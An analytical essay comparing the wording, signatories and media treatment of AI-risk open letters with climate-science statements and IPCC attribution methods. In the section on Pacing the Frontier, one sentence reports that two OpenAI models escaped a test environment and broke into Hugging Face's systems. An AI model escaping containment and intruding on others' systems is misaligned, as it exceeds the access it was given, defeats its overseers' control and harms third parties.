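| People will control AI | 8.8% | The presupposed risk |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Nothing directly |
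| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | The presupposed risk |

The researchers did not weight this sample to match the population, and people may have come up with their stated reasons afterwards. Still, fewer than a quarter of the people who disagreed said outright that AI would not cause extinction. Many more objected to ranking AI alongside risks such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Respondents often named climate change as more important, and younger people were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43.3% against 27.8%).

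The researchers noticed that people might read "alongside" as meaning that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs in a general portfolio of risks. Someone could reject the first reading and accept the other two. Some of the 26% may therefore have disagreed because they took the sentence to make a stronger claim than it did.

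### How the sentence became stronger

Since the day the statement was published, journalists, politicians and campaigners had also been repeating stronger claims than it makes. One of the first came from the Center for AI Safety itself, which headlined its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline adds the claim that the two risks are comparable in size, which the signatories had not asserted. The Center also wrote that a coalition of experts was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Establishing that would require evidence beyond a list of names, which shows only that the experts agree.

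The verb "warn" also matters, because people who warn of a risk are telling others that it exists. The New York Times headlined Roose's article "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", which asserted what the statement had only presupposed. Roose was more cautious in his opening sentence, where the leaders said that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat, but he also put AI "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The BBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", asserted only that extinction was possible.

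Both headlines were fairly accurate. A signatory who had read the sentence carefully had accepted that the risk existed, and a headline writer could hardly be expected to preserve the difference between presupposing the risk and asserting it. But the headlines attributed to Schneier a view he did not hold. He would have objected much less to the claim that AI was comparable to nuclear war, even though that claim goes further beyond the wording he signed.

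Other outlets added to what the statement says. Popular Science said AI's leading minds had proclaimed that "we are facing an 'extinction crisis'". The phrase "extinction crisis" does not appear in the statement, and it implies that the danger is already here. Information Age described the statement as a letter claiming that "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons".

On 12 June, UN Secretary-General Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts were demanding global action and had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity" as serious as the danger of nuclear war (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He had turned the statement's recommendation about priorities into a declaration about the size of the threat. When a journalist asked for his own assessment, he said that he took such warnings seriously and that they should not distract people from the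 harm digital technology was already doing. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, presented the comparison as Guterres's own in the headline and opening sentence, and mentioned the experts only further down.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more careful. In her annual speech to the European Parliament that September, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she quoted the sentence word for word. Just before it, she made her own claim that people should not underestimate "the very real threats" from AI, and she introduced the quotation by saying that hundreds of experts had "warned us". The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported her as saying that the experts had warned of an "urgent need" to mitigate the risk. Neither she nor the signatories had called it urgent, and Lazar,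 Howard and Narayanan had disputed its urgency when the statement came out.

Von der Leyen then asked for a body like the IPCC to study AI's risks and benefits. The quotation she had just read out was no substitute for such a study because it contained no findings.

By 2026 the comparison with nuclear war had become a campaign slogan. ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers and has more than 125 British ones as supporters, opens its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This line resembles the Center's 2023 headline and adds the same claim about the size of the risk. Below it, ControlAI claims that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to contain or control it, and that people can prevent the risk by prohibiting its development. These claims supply a date, a kind of AI, a reason to expect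 disaster and a remedy, all of which the Center left out in 2023. ControlAI attributes only the opening line to the experts, but a lawmaker who skims the page could easily think the experts had also asked for the ban.

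## What happened when AI statements asked for more

Two months before the 2023 statement, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that proposed a specific remedy and said how long it should last. In October 2025 the Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Few heads of the leading AI companies signed either text, but thousands of other people signed each one, including some who disagreed with much of it.

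### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable and cover every key developer, and governments would impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

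That gave readers plenty to object to. For instance, the letter didn't explain how to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested judging this by the amount of computation used in training and pausing above some threshold, but didn't say what the threshold should be.

The pause letter's factual claims are milder than its demands. It says that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and that AI laboratories are in an out-of-control race, but it never mentions extinction. It raises its most alarming possibilities as questions rather than claims, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Someone who thought AI could never kill everyone could therefore sign the letter more consistently than the extinction statement, which takes that risk for granted.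 Although the letter asks for much more, it isn't simply a stronger version of the later statement.

Meyer noticed that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the 2023 statement. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. The first three helped run companies that the proposed pause would have covered. Hinton still worked at Google in March but had left by the end of May, so his job may have affected his decisions as much as the wording did. Yoshua Bengio signed both the letter and the statement.

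### Signing a letter one disagrees with

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). The students sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not share what one respondent called the "apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count for either finding. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory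 had not read the whole letter.

They signed the letter because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, hoped to reach regulators. James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about extinction, said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk more seriously. Most of the others were more worried about problems such as lost jobs, misinformation and the concentration of power. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast.

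The sample is small, and people with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so we can't assume that most of the letter's thousands of signatories felt the same way. But a few people like Vardi are enough to show that people can sign a detailed text without agreeing with its details. Vardi signed the letter knowing that he disagreed with almost every line, whereas Bruce Schneier had signed the 2023 statement without paying enough attention to one word.

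This weakens the argument that asking for more must reduce the number of signatures. Although adding to a claim can't increase the number of people who agree with all of it, it can increase the number who sign, because some people treat signing as joining a campaign. Struckman and Kupiec credited the letter's concrete proposal with bringing people together. The Future of Life Institute knew that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter and said "that's OK".

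### What the 2025 statement would prohibit

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 30 words, only eight more than the 2023 statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted without both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably".

The sentence doesn't define superintelligence. Its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the press release on the Institute's website, requires only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 70% of tasks would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble. The difference could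 soon matter. In July 2026 Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

"Development" is also unclear, since it could include early research or mean only the final training run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, took the statement to forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. His *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time.

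The demand for a scientific consensus has a similar gap. Experts need a specific claim to agree on, and "safely" leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the ten imaginary experts give the same estimates as before, from 0.01% to 50%, for the chance that a proposed system would cause extinction. Three would call the system safe if "safely" means a chance below 1%, and seven would if it means below 10%. Even then, people could argue about whether seven out of ten is "broad".

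The statement requires a consensus among experts before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before governments prohibit it, so disagreement would keep the prohibition in place. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. One could defend that choice because extinction is irreversible.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether its conditions have been met, or how much support, in which country, would count as "strong public buy-in". According to Hardin, the Institute's poll of Americans found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. In the same release, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include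 anyone with no opinion.

### Dean Ball's objection and Max Tegmark's reply

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in November 2025. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a transcript of the debate, Ball called the ideas of a ban and of superintelligence "quite nebulous". He thought a ban would need a law that defined superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover useful systems. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared.

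Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore have to exempt some approved group, whose monopoly could itself be dangerous.

Tegmark replied that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that a system's harms were small enough to accept, as drug companies do. American regulators ask drug companies to measure all side effects, rather than specifically banning medicines that cause the severe birth defects thalidomide caused. He also said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build a nuclear reactor.

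Ball answered that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. He seems to be right, and the signatories had not agreed to a licensing system. The statement requires broad scientific consensus, but a panel can approve a drug while much of the profession disagrees. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, also said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", in the same press release in which Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it".

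Tegmark's reactor example shows that regulators can judge some technologies before anyone builds them. But engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown because they understand reactors well, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Ball's point about research is therefore harder to answer than Tegmark's.

According to Mowshowitz, Tegmark also argued that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The comparison works for the word "superintelligence", because lawmakers could define it later, as they did with a minimum working age. It works less well for "safely", because people disagree mostly about how much risk to accept.

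Ball objected to the condition for lifting the prohibition. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the drafters added the condition to appeal to people like Ball. Leaving out such a condition can also put off signatories. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post by Ishual and co-writers on the forum LessWrong, describes a different statement that some AI safety researchers declined to sign although they agreed with its view. One of their objections was that it had no clear mechanism for lifting the ban.

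Some of the researchers' other reasons for not signing had little to do with the content. They did not consider themselves experts, did not want to put themselves forward, or thought the safety community should save its political influence for later. Whether someone signed is therefore weak evidence of whether they agreed, as Vardi's case also shows.

### Who signed the call for a prohibition

Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 statement and this one. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Other signatories included Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter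 about AI safety.

The wording helps explain the breadth of support. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity as well as extinction, and the statement itself doesn't presuppose any of them. A trade unionist worried about jobs and a pastor worried about human dignity can both support a prohibition without believing that AI might kill everyone. The statement asks for much more than the 2023 one but assumes less about extinction.

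The press release names no head of a leading AI company among the signatories. In early 2026, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk to sign, which implies that they had not. Hassabis and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement, and Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, had signed the pause letter. According to the post, Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished there were more time, but they insisted that coordination was impossible. They may have believed that or been protecting their businesses.

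*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer text published in March, sets out principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. It brought together another coalition. Its website lists about forty organisations as supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, but none of the leading AI developers. A union's endorsement reflects its leaders' decision, and its members may think differently.

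### A request the companies would sign

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies found wording that their employers could support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says there is "a real risk" that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

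Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

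Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, said the statement played down the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either security failures that companies already have or machines that replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have lost important signatories.

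Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, also signed, and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. His case suggests that people care as much about which demands a text makes as about how many it makes. But his new employer or recent news may also have influenced his decision. Shortly before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

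Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" among the signatories. But Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's calculation that only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement. The rest may have agreed without saying so, or never seen it.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The number of signatures depends heavily on who is allowed to sign.

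| Text | Main request | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Anyone | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 |
| 2023 statement | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | AI scientists and other notable figures | More than 350 on the first day |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Anyone | 71,390 by July 2026 |
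| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Build the tools for a slowdown | Employees of leading AI companies | 1,224 within about a day |

The last column is weak evidence that demanding a prohibition is the best way to attract support. The Future of Life Institute reported about 15,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement's first day, and the total later grew almost fivefold with no change to the wording. About 5,000 of the signatures came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

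Comparing the same few people across texts is more informative. Altman and Hassabis didn't sign an earlier statement that asked their companies to stop, but they did sign the 2023 statement, which asked nothing specific of them. That fits the idea that people are less likely to sign a statement when its remedy would require sacrifices from them. It doesn't show that a factual claim, such as a probability of extinction, would also discourage them from signing, because none of these texts contains such a claim.

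Support for a statement may also depend on when it appears. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on one Saturday in September 2026, even if it reduced their growth. Three years earlier, the heads of the leading laboratories had not signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. AI systems were far more capable by 2026, so more of these leaders might have supported a more demanding text then than had supported a milder one in 2023.

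The texts may also have affected one another. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter weakened the 2023 statement, because opponents kept using the letter to claim that anyone worried about AI must want an immediate pause. Organisers also often find out what important people will sign before they publish. If they remove a demand that would have lost them fifty signatures, readers can't see that from the published list, so comparing finished texts probably understates how many signatures stronger wording loses.

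A fairer test would randomly assign AI researchers to read different versions of one statement, some with a probability or a remedy added. Each researcher would then say privately whether they agreed with it and whether they would sign it in public. Comparing the versions would show how much the additions reduced agreement and how much they reduced willingness to sign.

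## What the academies and the IPCC assert about warming

The eleven academies' 2005 statement is roughly a thousand words long, compared with 22 for the 2023 statement on AI. Most of the academies' assertions come early, under the heading "Climate change is real". Farber (2005) circulated the full text by email in *World scientists statement on global warming*.

| Assertion | Amount | How someone could check it |
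|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface warmed over the twentieth century | About 0.6 °C | Thermometer records |
| Carbon dioxide in the air has increased since 1750 | From 280 to over 375 parts per million | Air samples and air trapped in old ice |
| Human activities probably caused recent warming | Most of it | Attribution studies |
| Temperatures will keep rising until 2100 | 1.4 to 5.8 °C above the 1990 level | Waiting |

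Atmospheric carbon dioxide had therefore risen by about a third since 1750. The academies also cited warming below the ocean surface, rising sea levels and retreating glaciers. Scientists measure these in different ways, so a fault in the thermometers on land could not explain them all.

The academies ended by asking world leaders to do six things: acknowledge that the threat was clear and increasing, launch an international study of targets for greenhouse gas concentrations, identify cost-effective ways to cut emissions, help developing countries build scientific capacity, lead on clean energy, and support more research. They did not propose a tax or a specific target.

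A few sentences are harder to classify as fact or recommendation. The academies asked leaders to recognise that delay "will likely incur a greater cost", which is a factual claim inside a recommendation. They also wrote that the science was "sufficiently clear to justify nations taking prompt action". This is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about, but the academies stated it explicitly, so readers can dispute it.

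In a footnote, the academies adopted the United Nations definition of climate change, which covers only changes that people have caused. Under that definition, the heading "Climate change is real" already asserts human influence, without the qualifier "likely" that the academies used a few lines later.

The eleven academies relied on the IPCC for their claim about the human share of the warming, and recognised its conclusions as the international scientific consensus. Their signatures therefore show that eleven institutions with their own experts were willing to endorse a specific claim, not that each had investigated it separately.

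### Accepting the findings and rejecting the advice

The academies told governments what to do, so a critic might say that they were campaigning, as the Center for AI Safety was. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, accused them of campaigning at the time. Its article *The Pickett’s Charge of Climate Alarmism* argues that an academy should summarise a problem, explain the uncertainties and offer options if asked, and that the academies had moved from advice to advocacy by demanding action. The article also argues that emissions caps would impoverish the world and that the money would be better spent on eradicating malaria.

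None of this affects the measurements. The Institute itself called the rise in carbon dioxide and the 0.6 °C of warming "uncontroversial", but it did not say the same of the claim that humans caused most of the recent warming.

The Institute did attack one of the scientific claims, calling the forecast of 1.4 to 5.8 °C "unacceptably vague". Part of that range reflects uncertainty about how much people will emit, which climate scientists cannot remove. But the complaint was fair to raise, and the Institute could raise it because the academies had published the range.

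Politicians also treated the findings separately from the advice. According to the Institute, President Bush had called global warming "a serious long-term issue" but still refused to accept emissions targets. In the Senate Energy Committee's *National Academies of Science and Global Climate Change*, supporters of Senator Jeff Bingaman's climate work said they were doing most of what the academies recommended, except for the international study.

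According to Grist's *national science academies come out of the policy closet*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thought the academies were taking sides in a political battle and going well beyond settled science. His concern is reasonable, because people who dislike an institution's politics may start to doubt its facts. The academies' best protection is that other people made the measurements, so a reader who distrusts the academies can go to the measurements directly.

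Some later academy statements gave critics like Pielke more to object to. The water and climate scientist Peter Gleick collected a number of them in *Joint Statements on Climate Change from National Academies of Science* (2017). In 2009, thirteen academies declared the need for urgent action "indisputable", but people who agree on the temperature record can still dispute what is urgent. In 2015, British learned societies chose better wording, which people can accept without sharing the goal it mentions. They wrote that *if* the world wants a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, it must become carbon-free early in the second half of the century.

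### The dispute over the press release

The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, announced the 2005 statement in much stronger terms than the statement uses. In its announcement, *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), the society's president, Robert May, called American climate policy "misguided" and said that the Bush administration had "consistently refused to accept the advice" of the US National Academy of Sciences. He compared climate change to a runaway train and said that the world had never faced such a global threat.

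Two days after the release, Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences (2005), wrote to Senator Larry Craig that he was "very dismayed". His academy had not seen the release in advance. He said the release misrepresented both the joint statement and his academy's 1992 report, and that he had already written to May to complain.

May had quoted the 1992 report as calling greenhouse warming a threat "sufficient to justify action now", then added "by reducing emissions" in his own words. Alberts didn't tell Craig exactly what May had got wrong. He may have objected to that addition, since "action" could also mean research or preparation for a warmer climate.

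However, Alberts still supported the statement. He told Craig that the academies had prepared it carefully and that it was consistent with his own academy's reports from 1992 and 2001. The US National Academies' announcement, *Science Academies Issue Statements On Climate Change, African Development* (2005), followed the text closely and stressed cost-effective steps. The two presidents disagreed about how to publicise the statement, but neither retracted any of its assertions.

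The American signature was news, which may help explain why May made so much of it. Gleick's list shows that seventeen academies had endorsed the IPCC's conclusions in 2001 without the American one. The Mail & Guardian ran the headline *US scientists pile on pressure over climate change* (2005), although ten other academies had also signed. The statement also contained some politics. It said that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay, which The Independent took as "a veiled reference" to Bush. The Royal Society's web summary of the statement, *Global response to climate change* (2005), listed all six recommendations and none of the measurements.

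Alberts could refer a senator to a text with numbers and a stated level of confidence, but Schneier had no such text to cite when he objected to the headlines about the AI statement.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC has rewritten its claim about the causes of warming in each major report. In 1990 it found that the surface had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C in a century. The warming broadly matched what climate models predicted, but the IPCC did not attribute it to greenhouse gases. The Working Group I volume of the 2001 report gives some of the reasons: the models were at an early stage, long and reliable temperature records were scarce, and scientists knew too little about how much the climate varies naturally.

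The IPCC's Second Assessment Report (1995) went a little further, stating that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". "Discernible" doesn't indicate how large the influence was, so the statement would be true whether human activity had caused a tenth of the warming or all of it.

The historian Spencer Weart describes how the word got into the report. Government delegates must approve the summary of each IPCC report, and by the end of the 1995 meeting they were desperate and groggy. The British delegate suggested a subtle English word to Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, who proposed the sentence containing it. The delegates applauded, and the Saudis did not dare to object.

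Delegates kept the claim weak so that everybody in the room could accept it, and the 2023 statement was weakly worded for the same purpose. They were bargaining over how to summarise a report that scientists had written, and readers could compare the summary with the report. In later reports, the scientists replaced the sentence with claims that ruled out much more.

| Year | Claim | Warming it covers | Probability |
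|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "Discernible" human influence | Previous 100 years | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused "most" of it | Previous 50 years | Likely (at least 66%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused "most" of it | Since the mid-twentieth century | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the "dominant cause" | Since the mid-twentieth century | Extremely likely (at least 95%) |
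| 2021 | Human influence "has warmed" the air, ocean and land | Industrial era | "Unequivocal", a statement of fact |
| 2021 | Humans caused 0.8 to 1.3 °C | From 1850–1900 to 2010–2019 | Likely (at least 66%) |

The terms in the last column come from the IPCC's calibrated language. *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) gives the full scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Authors can instead rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. They judge each claim separately. For example, they thought it very likely that humans had contributed to surface melting in Greenland, but found only limited evidence of a human contribution to Antarctica's ice loss.

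The scale leaves room for disagreement, since authors who put a claim's probability at 70% and at 99% can both call it likely. Readers still know that an author who calls a claim likely does not put its probability as low as 40%.

On the IPCC's scale, a "likely" claim, such as the one the academies endorsed in 2005, could have a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The IPCC (2007) later explained that one reason for caution was that models still gave different estimates of the warming from natural causes and from human causes other than greenhouse gases. By 2007 researchers had run many more simulations, and the IPCC called the change from "likely" to "very likely" an advance.

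The probabilities rose, but the claim also changed. In 2001 the IPCC's science volume attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases, while its synthesis report, *Climate Change 2001* (2001), attributed it to "human activities", the wording the academies used. People also emit aerosols, tiny particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so the net human effect is smaller than the effect of greenhouse gases alone. Saying that human activities caused most of the warming is therefore a stronger claim than saying that greenhouse gases did.

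The 2021 sentence containing "unequivocal" rules out less than the 2013 one, even though the word sounds stronger. It would be true even if humans had caused only a tenth of the warming. The range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C is much more informative. The observed warming was about 1.06 °C, so even the bottom of the range means that humans caused most of it.

### How attribution works

According to the IPCC's *Attribution of climate change*, scientists who attribute a change to a cause must show that the change matches the expected effect of that cause and doesn't match the expected effects of plausible alternatives. For example, wet pavement isn't enough to show that it rained, because a street cleaner could also have wet it.

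To measure warming, researchers combine temperature readings from land and sea and compare recent years with 1850–1900, the earliest period with good enough global coverage. The surface was on average 1.06 °C warmer in 2010–2019 than in that period, with a 90% range of 0.88 to 1.21 °C. Averaging over a decade reduces the influence of single hot or cool years.

Researchers then use climate models to simulate the same period with and without human influence. Both sets of simulations include changes in the Sun and volcanic eruptions, and one set also includes everything people have added to the air. In Allan and colleagues' results, the simulations with human influence follow the observed warming, while those without it stay close to the nineteenth-century temperature.

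A model might match the total warming by luck if it exaggerates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols. Researchers therefore also compare patterns, often called fingerprints. Aerosols cool some regions more than others, and a volcanic eruption cools the planet for only a few years. A brighter Sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. The stratosphere did cool, but Allan and colleagues attribute most of the cooling in its lower part between 1979 and the mid-1990s to ozone loss, so that cooling is little evidence of the effect of greenhouse gases.

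The next step is a regression, a calculation of how much of each pattern the observations contain:

observed change = *a* × human pattern + *b* × natural pattern + noise

The numbers *a* and *b* are scaling factors. If *a* is 1, the model gets the size of the human effect right. If *a* is 0, the observations show no human effect.

A made-up example with two periods shows how the calculation works.

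| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Model, human causes only | +0.2 °C | +0.8 °C |
| Model, natural causes only | +0.1 °C | −0.1 °C |
| Observed | +0.28 °C | +0.62 °C |

Leaving out noise for the moment, this gives two equations:

0.2*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.28

0.8*a* − 0.1*b* = 0.62

Adding them gives *a* = 0.9, and the first equation then gives *b* = 1. The model produced 1 °C of human-caused warming, so the corrected figure is 0.9 °C, which is all of the observed warming. The natural contributions in the two periods cancel out. Real studies have far more observations than unknowns, so no pair of factors fits perfectly, and researchers look for the pair that fits best.

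Noise is the climate's own variation, such as the exchange of heat between ocean and air, which would happen even if nothing pushed the climate warmer or cooler. If noise could have changed each observation in the example by up to 0.1 °C, *a* could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1. That range excludes zero, so noise alone can't account for the warming, and it includes 1, so the model may have been right.

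To estimate how much the climate varies by itself, researchers run models for simulated centuries with outside influences held constant. The weakness of this method is that the ranges will be too narrow if the models vary less than the real climate does. Tree rings, ice cores and other natural archives offer a separate check. Allan and colleagues report with high confidence that the surface has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period for at least 2,000 years. If the climate often produced swings of this size by itself, some should appear in that record.

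A regression can also divide the warming only among the causes researchers include. An unknown natural cause with the same fingerprint as greenhouse gases would go unnoticed. But anyone who proposed such a cause would need to explain why the extra greenhouse gases had warmed the planet so much less than physics predicts.

The IPCC combined three methods in 2021 because any single one might be misleading. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), part of a yearly update of the IPCC's figures, describes how they were combined. The best estimate is the average of the three central results. The range must cover the 90% range from every method, but the IPCC calls it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, which leaves some room for errors that all three methods share.

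### The figures for 2010–2019

Allan and colleagues assessed how much each cause contributed to the warming from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019. They gave a best estimate only for the human total, and Forster and colleagues later calculated the other central figures in the same way.

| Cause | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| All human causes | 1.07 °C | 0.8 to 1.3 °C |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.40 °C | 1.0 to 2.0 °C |
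| Other human causes, mainly aerosols | −0.32 °C | −0.8 to 0.0 °C |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.03 °C | −0.1 to 0.1 °C |
| The climate's own variation | Not given | −0.2 to 0.2 °C |

The estimate for human-caused warming is 1.07 °C, which is 0.01 °C more than the observed 1.06 °C. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it means only that people caused roughly all of the warming. The likely range for human-caused warming is about 75% to 123% of the observed 1.06 °C. The share could exceed 100% because natural causes might have cooled the planet slightly, in which case people would have caused more warming than thermometers recorded.

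The central estimates for greenhouse gases and other human causes add up to 1.08 °C, which matches the human total apart from rounding. The ranges don't add up in the same way. If greenhouse gases had caused 1.0 °C of warming and aerosols had cooled the planet by 0.8 °C, the human total would be 0.2 °C. If greenhouse gases had caused 2.0 °C and aerosols had done nothing, it would be 2.0 °C. The range for the human total excludes both cases because neither fits the observed warming. If greenhouse gases caused a lot of warming, aerosols must have offset much of it. The total is therefore known more precisely than either part.

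### What would have refuted the claim

Each rival explanation for the warming could be tested. If the Sun had been responsible, it should have become brighter. Ralph Cicerone, who succeeded Alberts as president of the US academy, discussed this in a September 2005 statement to the Senate, which appears in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making* (2007). He said that satellites had measured the Sun's brightness since 1979 and that recent analyses had found no detectable long-term trend. Strong brightening would have cast serious doubt on the claim about human activity. Cicerone added that knowledge of the Sun's brightness before 1979 was rudimentary.

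The IPCC (2007) pointed out that the oceans and the air had both warmed, at a time when known natural causes would probably have cooled the planet. If heat had merely moved from the oceans into the air, the oceans should have cooled. The claim of a human cause would also have failed if simulations without human causes had matched the observed warming, or if the simulated pattern of human-caused warming had to be scaled down to almost zero to fit the observations.

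In answers to the same Senate committee, the hurricane researcher William Gray, a dissenter, agreed that people were warming the planet but thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add only about 0.3 °C. The NASA climate scientist James Hansen put the figure at about 3 °C, give or take 1 °C.

Carbon dioxide had reached 410 parts per million by 2019. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so the rise from 280 produces about 55% of the effect of a doubling. That would eventually be less than 0.2 °C by Gray's figure and about 1.7 °C by Hansen's. The full effect takes a long time to appear because the oceans warm slowly. The comparison with the observed 1.06 °C is rough, because other gases and aerosols also affect temperature. But Gray would have to explain most of the warming by something other than carbon dioxide, and under the 2021 ranges natural causes can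 account for little of it.

Hansen took a similar risk in 1988, when he showed Congress three scenarios for future warming. By 2005, temperatures had closely followed the one he considered most plausible. He called the close match "fortuitous" because he had used a figure of 4.2 °C of warming per doubling of CO2 in his 1988 model, which he now thought was too high. Because a forecast can be right partly by luck, the case for human causes depends on many tests.

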